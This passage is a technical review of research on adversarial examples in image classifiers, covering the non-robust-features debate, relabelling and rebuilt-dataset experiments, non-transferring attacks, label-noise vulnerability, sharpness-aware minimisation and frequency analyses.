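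On ordinary test images, this classifier scored 23.5% after training on the random-label dataset and 6.81% after training on the fixed-shift dataset. Chance is 10%, so robust information does leak into the random-label dataset. The full network's matching score on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, though Goh compared the 23.5% with 88%, which is the score for restricted ImageNet. The robust features alone scored 13.5 points above chance, about a quarter of the full network's 53.3.

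A quarter is a lower limit, because Goh used only linear features, and a deep network might extract more robust information from the same images. The control experiment gave a similar result. With random labels, a new network trained on perturbations from an adversarially trained network scored 25.2%.

In the fixed-shift dataset, the ten robust features did slightly worse than guessing, as expected if they point to the wrong class. Goh concluded that most of the 43.7% plausibly comes from non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage is a valid concern and said it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-shift dataset. The main figure for non-robust features should therefore be 43.7%, or 33.4% in the replication, rather than 63.3%.

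### Is the new network just copying the old one?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a different explanation. A trained network computes the perturbations, so the relabelled images contain information about that network. Wallace argued that training on these images is an indirect form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs to behave the same way, and that the adversarial perturbations are not needed.

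To show this, Wallace trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data. The network then classified 63.1% of test images correctly. Wallace ran it on all 50,000 training images, kept only the ones it misclassified, and replaced their labels with its predictions. This left 18,768 unperturbed photographs, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these classified 49.7% of the ordinary test set correctly.

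In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, then used it to label photographs of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The labels, such as "8" for a dress, were meaningless to a person. A new network trained on the clothing images and these labels then classified 91.04% of MNIST's test digits correctly, although it had not been trained on any images of digits.

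In reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the word "distillation" but disputed that it is a rival explanation. Their experiments also work when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying the old network's weights. It must be learning to use the same features, which is their own hypothesis. They explained Wallace's result in the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on that mistake learns to connect green with "frog", which helps it recognize real frogs.

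They also argued that copying a network's answers does not guarantee a useful copy. Other researchers had tried and failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Nakkiran had made adversarial examples that fooled the original network, but a new network learned nothing useful from them.

A network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbation, as Wallace showed, but this does not explain the fixed-shift result. In Wallace's dataset, each label depends on the first network's output for that particular photograph, so the choice of label carries information. The labels in the fixed-shift dataset depend only on the true class, so every cat is labeled "deer". Without the perturbations, a new network would learn the shifted labels and get almost every test image wrong, so the useful information has to be in the perturbations.

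Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples made from the first, classified 23 of the 32 points correctly. The labels had no pattern to learn, so the first network must have passed on what it had memorised. Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. Memorisation would not have helped in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, because they used test photographs that neither network had seen.

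Two theoretical papers support the idea that perturbations can carry this much information. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) shows that, for a network with one hidden layer and training examples at right angles to one another, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise, even if they change only a few pixels. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) removes the restriction on the data but requires very wide networks. Its main theorem is that a classifier trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled images. Deep networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 reach only 63.3% or 43.7% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for clean training, so the theorem explains why the effect can occur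 but not how large it is in practice.

Hendrycks and Gilmer, who also commented on the paper, provided evidence that does not involve a first network. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the pair showed that models can learn to classify images from the high-frequency component alone, which records very fine detail and looks meaningless to people. This shows that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that people do not use, though it does not show that those patterns are non-robust in the formal sense.

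Both networks in the relabelling experiment learn from labelled images, so the patterns they pick up might be a product of that training method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* by testing other training methods.

### Rebuilding images from a network's features

The relabelling experiments show that a network can learn from non-robust features alone. If these features also make networks vulnerable, a network trained on images without them should be robust even after standard training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by trying to remove them from the training images.

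They could not edit individual features, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the list of numbers in that network's next-to-last layer when it is given image x. The last layer only takes weighted sums of these numbers, so they are the features the network uses to make its predictions.

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and pick another training image x₀ at random, whatever its class.
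3. Starting from x₀, change the pixels by gradient descent until the network's features come as close as possible to those of x:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

4. Store the rebuilt image x_r with the label y.
5. Repeat for every training image, then give a new network standard training on the stored images.

The descent runs for 1,000 steps and, unlike an attack, can change the image by any amount as long as the result is a valid image.

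The random starting image x₀ is meant to prevent features that the robust network ignores from helping to predict the label y. Those features should stay as they were in x₀, which was chosen without regard to y. This reasoning assumes that the descent leaves the ignored features alone, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that they could not ensure this.

A control experiment repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one, producing a non-robust dataset. Images in the robust dataset resemble x, the image whose label they carry, but those in the non-robust dataset resemble x₀, so a picture of a truck may carry the label "horse". In a further variation, the descent started from random noise and ran for 10,000 steps.

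Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on all of these datasets and attacked them with PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, non-robust dataset (from images) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
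| Standard training, non-robust dataset (from noise) | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |
| Standard training, robust dataset (from images) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, robust dataset (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

The most telling comparison is between the two datasets built from images, which differ only in the network used as the filter. Networks trained on these datasets have clean accuracies about two points apart, but under attack with a budget of 0.25, one classifies 48.2% of test images correctly and the other 0.8%. Neither network was adversarially trained, so the difference must come from the training images.

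The non-robust dataset is further evidence that networks can learn from patterns people cannot see. Its images look mislabelled, but a network trained on them still classifies 87.7% of real photographs correctly. Unlike the fixed-shift dataset, it does not rule out leakage of robust features, because it has no version with shifted labels.

The robust dataset gives much less protection than adversarial training, which reaches 82.5% at the same budget. Ilyas and colleagues found that this is partly because their network was less robust on rebuilt images it hadn't trained on, and partly because it was less robust still on natural images. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt versions of the test images, and 48.27% on ordinary test photographs.

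They also checked whether a weak attack had inflated the measured robust accuracy. They ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a second attack with a different loss function, and robust accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. They could not use AutoAttack, which did not yet exist in 2019.

### How the robust dataset has held up

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and larger budgets. Using an ℓ2-robust network as the filter, they measured about 19% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, they measured about 12%. Both figures are well above the zero that standard training on ordinary images usually gives, but far too low for a useful defence.

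Li and colleagues also varied the data augmentation, the random changes that a trainer makes to each image so that the network sees many versions of it. These changes have nothing to do with an attacker, but they had a large effect:

| Augmentation when training on the robust dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Random mirroring | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
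| Random cropping | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Mirroring and cropping | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Mirroring, cropping and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

The stored images are the same in every row, yet ℓ2 robust accuracy more than doubles from the first row to the last, so robustness depends on how a network learns from the images as well as on what they contain. The table may also explain why Tsilivis, Su and Kempe had earlier reported that the robust dataset gives no robustness under ℓ∞ AutoAttack. According to Li and colleagues, the earlier study did not use augmentation in training.

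Crawford and colleagues tested the dataset at larger budgets still. They used an adversarially trained network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as the filter and attacked the resulting networks with 100 steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 3/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
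| Standard training, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Standard training, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, training on the robust dataset gives no more protection than training on the non-robust one. But at 3/255, it gives 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for standard training. These attacks tried to make the model predict a specific wrong class for each image, which is harder than causing any error, so robust accuracy would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

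The 2.0% is consistent with the 48.2% from 2019 because the two tests allowed perturbations of very different sizes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, about seven times the 0.25 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed. Their figures fell by more than half when the limit rose from 0.25 to 0.5.

The pattern is similar on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At 3/255, a network trained on a robust version of SVHN had 66.3% robust accuracy, compared with 47.7% for standard training. At 8/255, it had 12.7%, compared with 4.0% for standard training and 63.2% for adversarial training.

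### Why do the robust images fail to make a robust network?

Li and colleagues took the shortfall as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. They think even a network trained on robust features has weaknesses of its own, which only a method such as adversarial training can remove. If they are right, attacks on these networks should mostly exploit adversarial bugs, which are quirks specific to the network under attack.

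Crawford and colleagues tested this prediction with separately trained copies of the network and found the opposite. At 8/255, fewer than one in ten successful attacks looked like a bug. Most successful attacks appeared to alter features that all the copies had learned, so the network must have learned non-robust features from the robust dataset.

To see what those features were like, they repeated the rebuilding procedure with the network trained on the robust dataset as the filter. The new images mostly resembled the starting image x₀, as in the non-robust dataset. If the network had kept the robust features, the images should have resembled x, the image whose label they carried. This comparison was visual and had no score, but it agrees with the attack results.

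Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many brittle ones. For example, a cat's outline is hard to erase with a small perturbation because it covers many pixels. A short stretch of the outline may also help to predict "cat", but an attacker can erase it easily. Any image that shows the whole outline also shows each stretch, and standard training does not favor the whole outline over its parts. So a dataset alone does not determine which features a network will use, because a feature depends partly on how the network processes the image.

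This explanation fits the augmentation results, since random cropping makes it risky to rely on one small detail. It also weakens a 2019 conclusion by Ilyas and colleagues, that standard training can produce a robust model if non-robust features are filtered out of the dataset. Their filter did not remove all such features, and the resulting network is robust only to small perturbations.

The evidence still supports a more modest conclusion, that changing only the training images can change how robust a network is. The gap between 42.2% and 3.7% at 3/255 is too large to dismiss, and Li and colleagues found a real though smaller effect with AutoAttack. Engstrom and colleagues used the robust dataset to argue that no standard ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, makes a network vulnerable regardless of the training data. That argument now holds only for small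 perturbation budgets. They had also said that they did not regard adversarial examples as purely a result of the dataset, and the later experiments support that view.

The central claim, that brittle patterns in ordinary photographs are useful for classification, rests mainly on the fixed-shift experiment and does not depend on the robust dataset. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the experiment with a lower score, and neither leakage nor learning from mistaken labels explains the result. The experiment shows that standard attacks exploit useful patterns at least some of the time, but it cannot show what share of adversarial examples arises this way.

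## Do all adversarial examples come from useful features?

The fixed-shift experiment shows that ordinary attacks can alter patterns that help to classify real photographs, but it doesn't rule out attacks that work in other ways. Nakkiran set out two possible worlds, following a description that Ilyas and colleagues had given him. In the first, attacks exploit bugs, meaning directions that carry no information about the classes, and in the second they exploit directions that carry such information.

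If an attack exploits a bug in one network, we have no particular reason to expect other networks to share it, so the attack should not transfer to them. A new network trained on the attacked images, with the attacker's labels, would learn to depend on the bug and then fail on real photographs. If the attacker alters a useful pattern instead, the attack should transfer, and a new network should learn something about the real classes from the relabelled images.

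### Transfer and shared features

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that the adversarial perturbations of an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of this space. Ilyas and colleagues later interpreted the shared directions as non-robust features.

To test this, they trained five different architectures on the fixed-shift images made with a ResNet-50. They compared each architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a standard network of that architecture. Architectures that reached higher accuracy were also fooled more often. The pattern was the same when they counted a network as fooled only if it chose the attacker's target class, a check that Nakkiran had suggested.

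We would expect this trend if networks shared features, but five architectures are a small sample. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might do well on the relabelled images and be vulnerable to transferred attacks for some other reason. Two networks could also share a flaw because they learned from the same data. Transfer also has limits. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained with different kinds of learning objective.

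Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, examined whether attacks that transfer to a second network cause the same mistake there. If an attack makes one network classify a cat as a dog, a second network may also classify it as a dog, or as a frog. Most transferred attacks produced the same mistake, as we would expect if the networks shared features. But different mistakes occurred even between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, different mistakes made up around 20% of cases for one single-step attack.

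Their explanation is that one perturbation can contain both "dog" and "frog" features, which the two networks weigh differently. They built perturbations to push two networks towards two different random classes at once, which worked on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Then they trained new networks on these images, using either the first network's target as the label or the second's. When the attacked networks were two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, a new ResNet-18 reached 50.1% accuracy on ordinary test images with one set of labels and 59.2% with the other, so the same images held useful patterns for two wrong classes. Some of this accuracy may come from robust features, because random labels let those leak in. One of the other combinations also scored only 10.2%, which is chance. Still, the result suggests that an attack can fail to transfer without being a bug, because two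 networks can use the same useful patterns to different degrees.

### An attack built not to transfer

Nakkiran wanted adversarial examples with no useful features, but ordinary PGD is likely to add some. For example, blue helps to recognise planes because they usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran's method tries to cancel such changes by checking them against other networks.

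1. Train a ResNet-18, f, on CIFAR-10, and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights.
2. Take an image x with correct label y and choose a wrong target class t.
3. Compute the change that would make f more confident in t.
4. Compute the change that would, on average, make the other ten networks more confident in y.
5. Add the two, take a small step in that direction, and project back into the perturbation budget.
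6. Repeat for ten steps.

In symbols, each step is

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_k-\alpha\Big[\nabla_x L(f,x_k,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i,x_k,y)\Big]\Big)$$

If making the image bluer would push all eleven networks towards "plane", the second term penalises doing so. The final change fools f, but the other ten networks still classify the image correctly.

Nakkiran then tested the attack on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to build it. He also repeated the fixed-shift experiment with the new images, training a network to label every perturbed cat a "deer" and so on for the other classes. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm and 2.5 in ℓ2 norm.

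| Attack | Fools f | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after fixed-shift training, correct labels | Accuracy after fixed-shift training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools its target network almost every time but almost never fools another network. A network trained on images made with this attack learns from the visible animals and labels cats as deer, so it fails to learn the true classes.

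The 2.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a fixed-shift dataset the visible animals can outweigh a faint useful pattern. Random labels give a cleaner test, since even a faint pattern would then help. In their 2026 paper, Crawford and colleagues trained on Nakkiran-style images with random labels and got 11.3% accuracy, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks.

That figure also helps to test a suggestion by Waseda and colleagues that the attack may exploit useful patterns that f uses but the other ten networks neglect. If so, those patterns would have been the best guide to the labels in the random-label dataset, and a new network should have learned at least some of them, but it learned almost nothing. The test is not conclusive, because a new network might overlook the same patterns as the ten did, but it favours Nakkiran's view that these adversarial examples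 are bugs.

### Vulnerability from wrong labels alone

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which every useful pattern is robust. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either white, with pixel values of +1, or black, with values of −1, plus random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. 10% of the images have the wrong label. Checking whether the average pixel value is above or below zero separates white from black perfectly, and no attacker can defeat this rule by changing each pixel by less than 0.9.

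Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, and the network could not learn to classify some of them as black. Pixel noise lets the network distinguish the mislabelled images, but to fit their labels, its output must change sharply between nearly identical images.

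Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved a general version of this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020). Suppose most of the data lie in a few small regions of radius ρ, each containing only one class, and a fraction η of the labels are flipped at random. If the training set is large enough, every region will contain at least one mislabelled image. Any classifier that fits the training set perfectly must give the wrong answer at that image, which is at most 2ρ from every other point in the region. An attacker who can move an input by up to 2ρ can therefore fool any such classifier anywhere in these regions.

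For the black and white squares there are two regions, with ρ = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The theorem's condition on the number of training images m, for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, becomes

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{0.1}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With δ = 0.01, about 106 images are enough to guarantee vulnerability at a budget of 0.2. Nakkiran's network failed at a budget of 0.01, a twentieth of the size, so memorising wrong labels did much more damage than the theorem guarantees. Sanyal and colleagues noted the same gap between theory and practice. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthened the theory by showing that, for models that fit their training data perfectly, random labelling mistakes guarantee nearly as much vulnerability as mistakes chosen by an adversary.

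Real datasets contain wrong labels too. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that standard networks had memorised but adversarially trained networks had not. When they gave random labels to a growing share of MNIST, errors under attack rose sharply, while errors on clean test images rose much more slowly. In a simplified two-digit version, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. But removing wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust, so memorised mistakes are only one source of vulnerability.

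### What the two sides disagree about

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They called the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause vulnerability, which theorists had already shown. They also said the non-transferring attack supported their view. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of transfer against learning, it fell on the existing trend line, because its adversarial examples barely transferred and models learned almost nothing from them.

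Nakkiran agrees with the main point, that standard PGD finds features, but his results weaken the argument that the useful patterns in the perturbations are strong enough to outweigh the visible content of the images. In his ℓ∞ experiment, the network trained on fixed-shift images gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, the reverse of the original result. His networks and attack settings differed from the original ones, and the network's 23.7% accuracy is still more than twice chance. So the patterns are present, but whether they outweigh the visible content depends on the attack's design.

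### How many attacks are bugs?

If both kinds exist, the next thing to find out is how common each one is. Crawford and colleagues estimated this with their test on separately trained copies of the attacked network. They averaged the predicted probabilities of four such copies and compared that average before and after the attack. Their score is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\ \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{d_{y,t}}$$

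where f̃ is the averaged prediction and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor is the typical distance between the copies' predictions for two unmodified images, one from the original class y and one from the adversarial class t. A score of 1 means that, to the copies, the perturbed cat differs from the original cat about as much as a real dog would. A score near 0 suggests a bug.

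Crawford and colleagues counted the attacks that scored below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Even the 0.10 limit is strict. Suppose there are two classes and the copies normally give the right one a 95% probability. An attack that lowers this to 90% scores about 0.10, and one that lowers it to 85% scores about 0.17, though the copies still choose the right class in both cases. The counts therefore include only the clearest bugs, and many of the other attacks may be mixtures. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

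The table shows what share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.10. Dashes mark budgets with no reported share.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training: robust accuracy | Standard training: bugs among successful attacks | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
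| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For the standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, and at 8/255 almost none are. Crawford and colleagues infer that reaching a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a useful feature, and that PGD mostly alters features when the budget is large enough. The adversarially trained network follows the same pattern at larger budgets. They conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as making features more robust, though more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255 still looked like bugs.

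These shares cover only the adversarial examples that PGD finds. Bugs made up just 0.2% of those at 8/255, but almost every image has a bug within that budget. Nakkiran's attack, using the same budget, fooled a standard network on 98.6% of images, and its adversarial examples hardly ever transferred.

The score's main assumption is that separate copies learn much the same features. Earlier research found this to be roughly true of convolutional networks, the type that Crawford and colleagues used. Crawford and colleagues expect it to fail where accuracy varies a lot between training runs. A useful feature that only one copy has learned would then look like a bug. Waseda and colleagues found that near-identical networks can make different mistakes, which suggests that this can happen to some extent even with convolutional networks.

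The opposite error is also possible. All the copies learn from the same training images, so they may memorise the same wrong labels or chance patterns. An attack that exploits such a shared flaw would change every copy's prediction and be wrongly counted as an attack on a useful feature.

### Do bugs survive small changes to the image?

A second test, which doesn't rely on comparing networks, is whether an attack still works after the image is transformed. During training, Crawford and colleagues randomly mirrored, cropped and slightly rotated the images and varied their colours, which encourages a network to use features that survive these changes. An attack that alters those features should survive the changes too, whereas an attack on a small blind spot should not.

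They applied the same random changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. The attacker's label survived for 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples, but for only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method. The attacked network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of Nakkiran's examples. This supports the idea that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, as do plots of the loss around a few examples. The loss for the attacker's label had a narrow, steep dip near Nakkiran's examples, but was about as flat near ordinary adversarial examples as near real photographs.

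### Removing bugs without changing the features

If bugs sit in sharp dips, a training method that flattens the loss might remove them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method, designed to improve clean accuracy. It looks for weights w that keep the loss low even after the worst small change v to the weights themselves:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|<r}L(w+v,x,y)\Big]$$

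Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, but it trains against worst-case changes to the model's weights instead of the image. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that SAM alone gives some robustness without lowering clean accuracy, and suggests that this is because it encourages the model to learn more robust features.

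Crawford and colleagues found a different cause. SAM greatly reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks, both on CIFAR-10 and on the house numbers of SVHN:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: bugs | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 47.7% | 34.7% | 64.0% | 0.2% |
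| SVHN, 5/255 | 17.5% | 21.5% | 29.4% | 0.1% |

They then measured how large a perturbation must be to alter the features themselves, using the copies to guide the attack. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.013 in the ℓ∞ norm (about 3/255) with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 (about 13/255) for an adversarially trained network. SAM also made little difference on SVHN. So SAM seems to remove bugs but leave the useful features as brittle as before.

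How much this helps depends on the budget. On SVHN at 3/255, robust accuracy rose by 16 points. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, attacks succeeded by exploiting bugs on more than a third of test images under standard training and about one in seven under SAM. Yet robust accuracy rose by less than four points, because on most of the images where SAM had blocked a bug-based attack, PGD still succeeded by altering useful features. Engstrom and colleagues had warned of this in 2019.

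## Are non-robust features real properties of the data or products of one training method?

Networks can learn to classify real photographs from brittle patterns alone, but the relabelling experiments don't show what those patterns are. They might be ordinary parts of a photograph that people overlook. Or perhaps only a network trained on labels would pick them out, in which case calling them features of the data would be misleading.

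### Fine detail that people overlook

Any digital image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry the large areas of light and colour, and fine stripes (high frequencies) carry changes from one pixel to the next. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) kept only the high frequencies of the photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and trained and tested networks on the resulting images. A person has to amplify these images to see anything in them, yet the networks classified more than 50% of the test set correctly. Networks trained and tested on only the lowest frequencies, which reduce a photograph to blobs of colour, were more than 30% accurate.

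Hendrycks and Gilmer, a co-author of the paper behind this result, brought it into the 2019 debate. They argued that adversarial examples are one case of a familiar problem, in which a model learns superficial correlations, does well on test images from the same source as its training images, and fails when the correlations change. Bad weather or a poor camera may change them by accident, while an attacker looks for the most damaging change. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a modified version of MNIST in which the position of one pixel reveals the digit. A network trained on it does badly on images without the pixel.

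On this view, adversarial training may only replace one set of superficial correlations with another. Yin and colleagues found that it raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on blurred images from 72.7% to 82.1% but lowered its accuracy on images with simulated fog from 90.0% to 72.6%. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the experiment on high frequencies and replied that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have, rather than as a result of using predictive patterns.

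Non-robust features can be coarse patterns as well as fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies, and that the network was sensitive to noise at all but the very lowest. JPEG compression discards fine detail but fails as a defence because the attacker can use coarser patterns instead. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that the frequencies that matter depend on the dataset. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable at both high and low frequencies, but networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, are vulnerable mainly at low ones. The model matters too, because perturbations against a network that relies more on low frequencies are more concentrated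 there. Non-robust features therefore depend partly on the data and partly on how a model processes it.

### Small pieces of recognisable things

Frequency also says little about what a pattern has to do with the object in the picture. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon asked whether brittle patterns are separate from the things people recognise or are small pieces of them. They distinguished three types of feature:

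- **Type A** features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small, predictive pieces of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that have no connection with the robust patterns.

To look for type B features, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, which should teach mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should predict the class. If all brittle patterns were unrelated artefacts, the rebuilt images would not contain them and the networks could only guess. If brittle patterns are pieces of robust ones, rebuilding a dog should also restore its nose, and the networks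 should recognise some of the images.

They trained one set of networks with random labels and another with permuted labels, which are a version of the fixed shift. They used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs in nine classes. The last three columns give accuracy on images rebuilt with networks trained at different ℓ2 budgets.

| Training data | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | Rebuilt, budget 1 |
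|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, permuted labels | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random labels | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, permuted labels | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 23.7% |

The networks trained with random labels do at least twice as well as guessing, but robust features can leak into their training data. Permuted labels prevent this, but the evidence from CIFAR-10 is then weak, because the networks score only one to three points above the 10% expected from guessing. These scores probably understate the role of type B features, since the visible content of the training images pushes the networks towards wrong answers. On ImageNet-9, the scores with permuted labels are about twice the 11% that Springer and colleagues took as chance. That baseline may be too low, because they adopted the classes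 from the restricted ImageNet of Ilyas and colleagues, where more than half the categories are dogs.

Crawford and colleagues later reached the same idea in a different way. They found that networks trained on robust images still learned brittle features, such as short stretches of a cat's outline.

The idea also helps explain why networks share some features more than others. Springer and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on images rebuilt from another network's features. It recognised 58.3% of the images when the other network had standard training, and 79.9% when the other network had adversarial training with a budget of just 1/16. The researchers suggest that many different pieces of a dog predict "dog" equally well, so each standard network learns its own selection, while the larger pattern is common to all of them. Consistent with this, attacks made with a slightly robust network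 were much better than those made with a standard one at making other networks predict a chosen wrong class.

### Do other training methods learn the same features?

All these networks learned from labels. Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that success at classification is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. If someone stamps a mark on every training image of a cat, a network will learn that the mark means "cat", even though it has nothing to do with cats. A feature that captures something about the images themselves should also help models that learn in other ways.

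They tried three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without labels:

- **Contrastive learning** makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. The network learns to represent the two copies similarly and copies of other images differently.
- **Masked-image modelling** hides patches of an image, and the network learns to fill them in.
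- **Diffusion** adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to remove it.

They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet by the 2019 procedure, using supervised networks as filters. They trained a network on each version with each of the three methods and with supervised learning. They then froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its internal representation using the labels of the same dataset, and tested the classifier on ordinary images.

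Let U(g, T) be the test accuracy when method T learns from images that contain only the features g, and let U(T) be its accuracy when it learns from the original images. The overall score of g is its worst result over the four methods:

$$\min_{T}\ \frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}$$

Dividing by U(T) prevents a method that is poor even on ordinary images from dominating the result.

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
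|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.13 |

In 2019, the two kinds of CIFAR-10 dataset had seemed about equally useful when judged by supervised learning alone. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning tricks that work for one method of learning.

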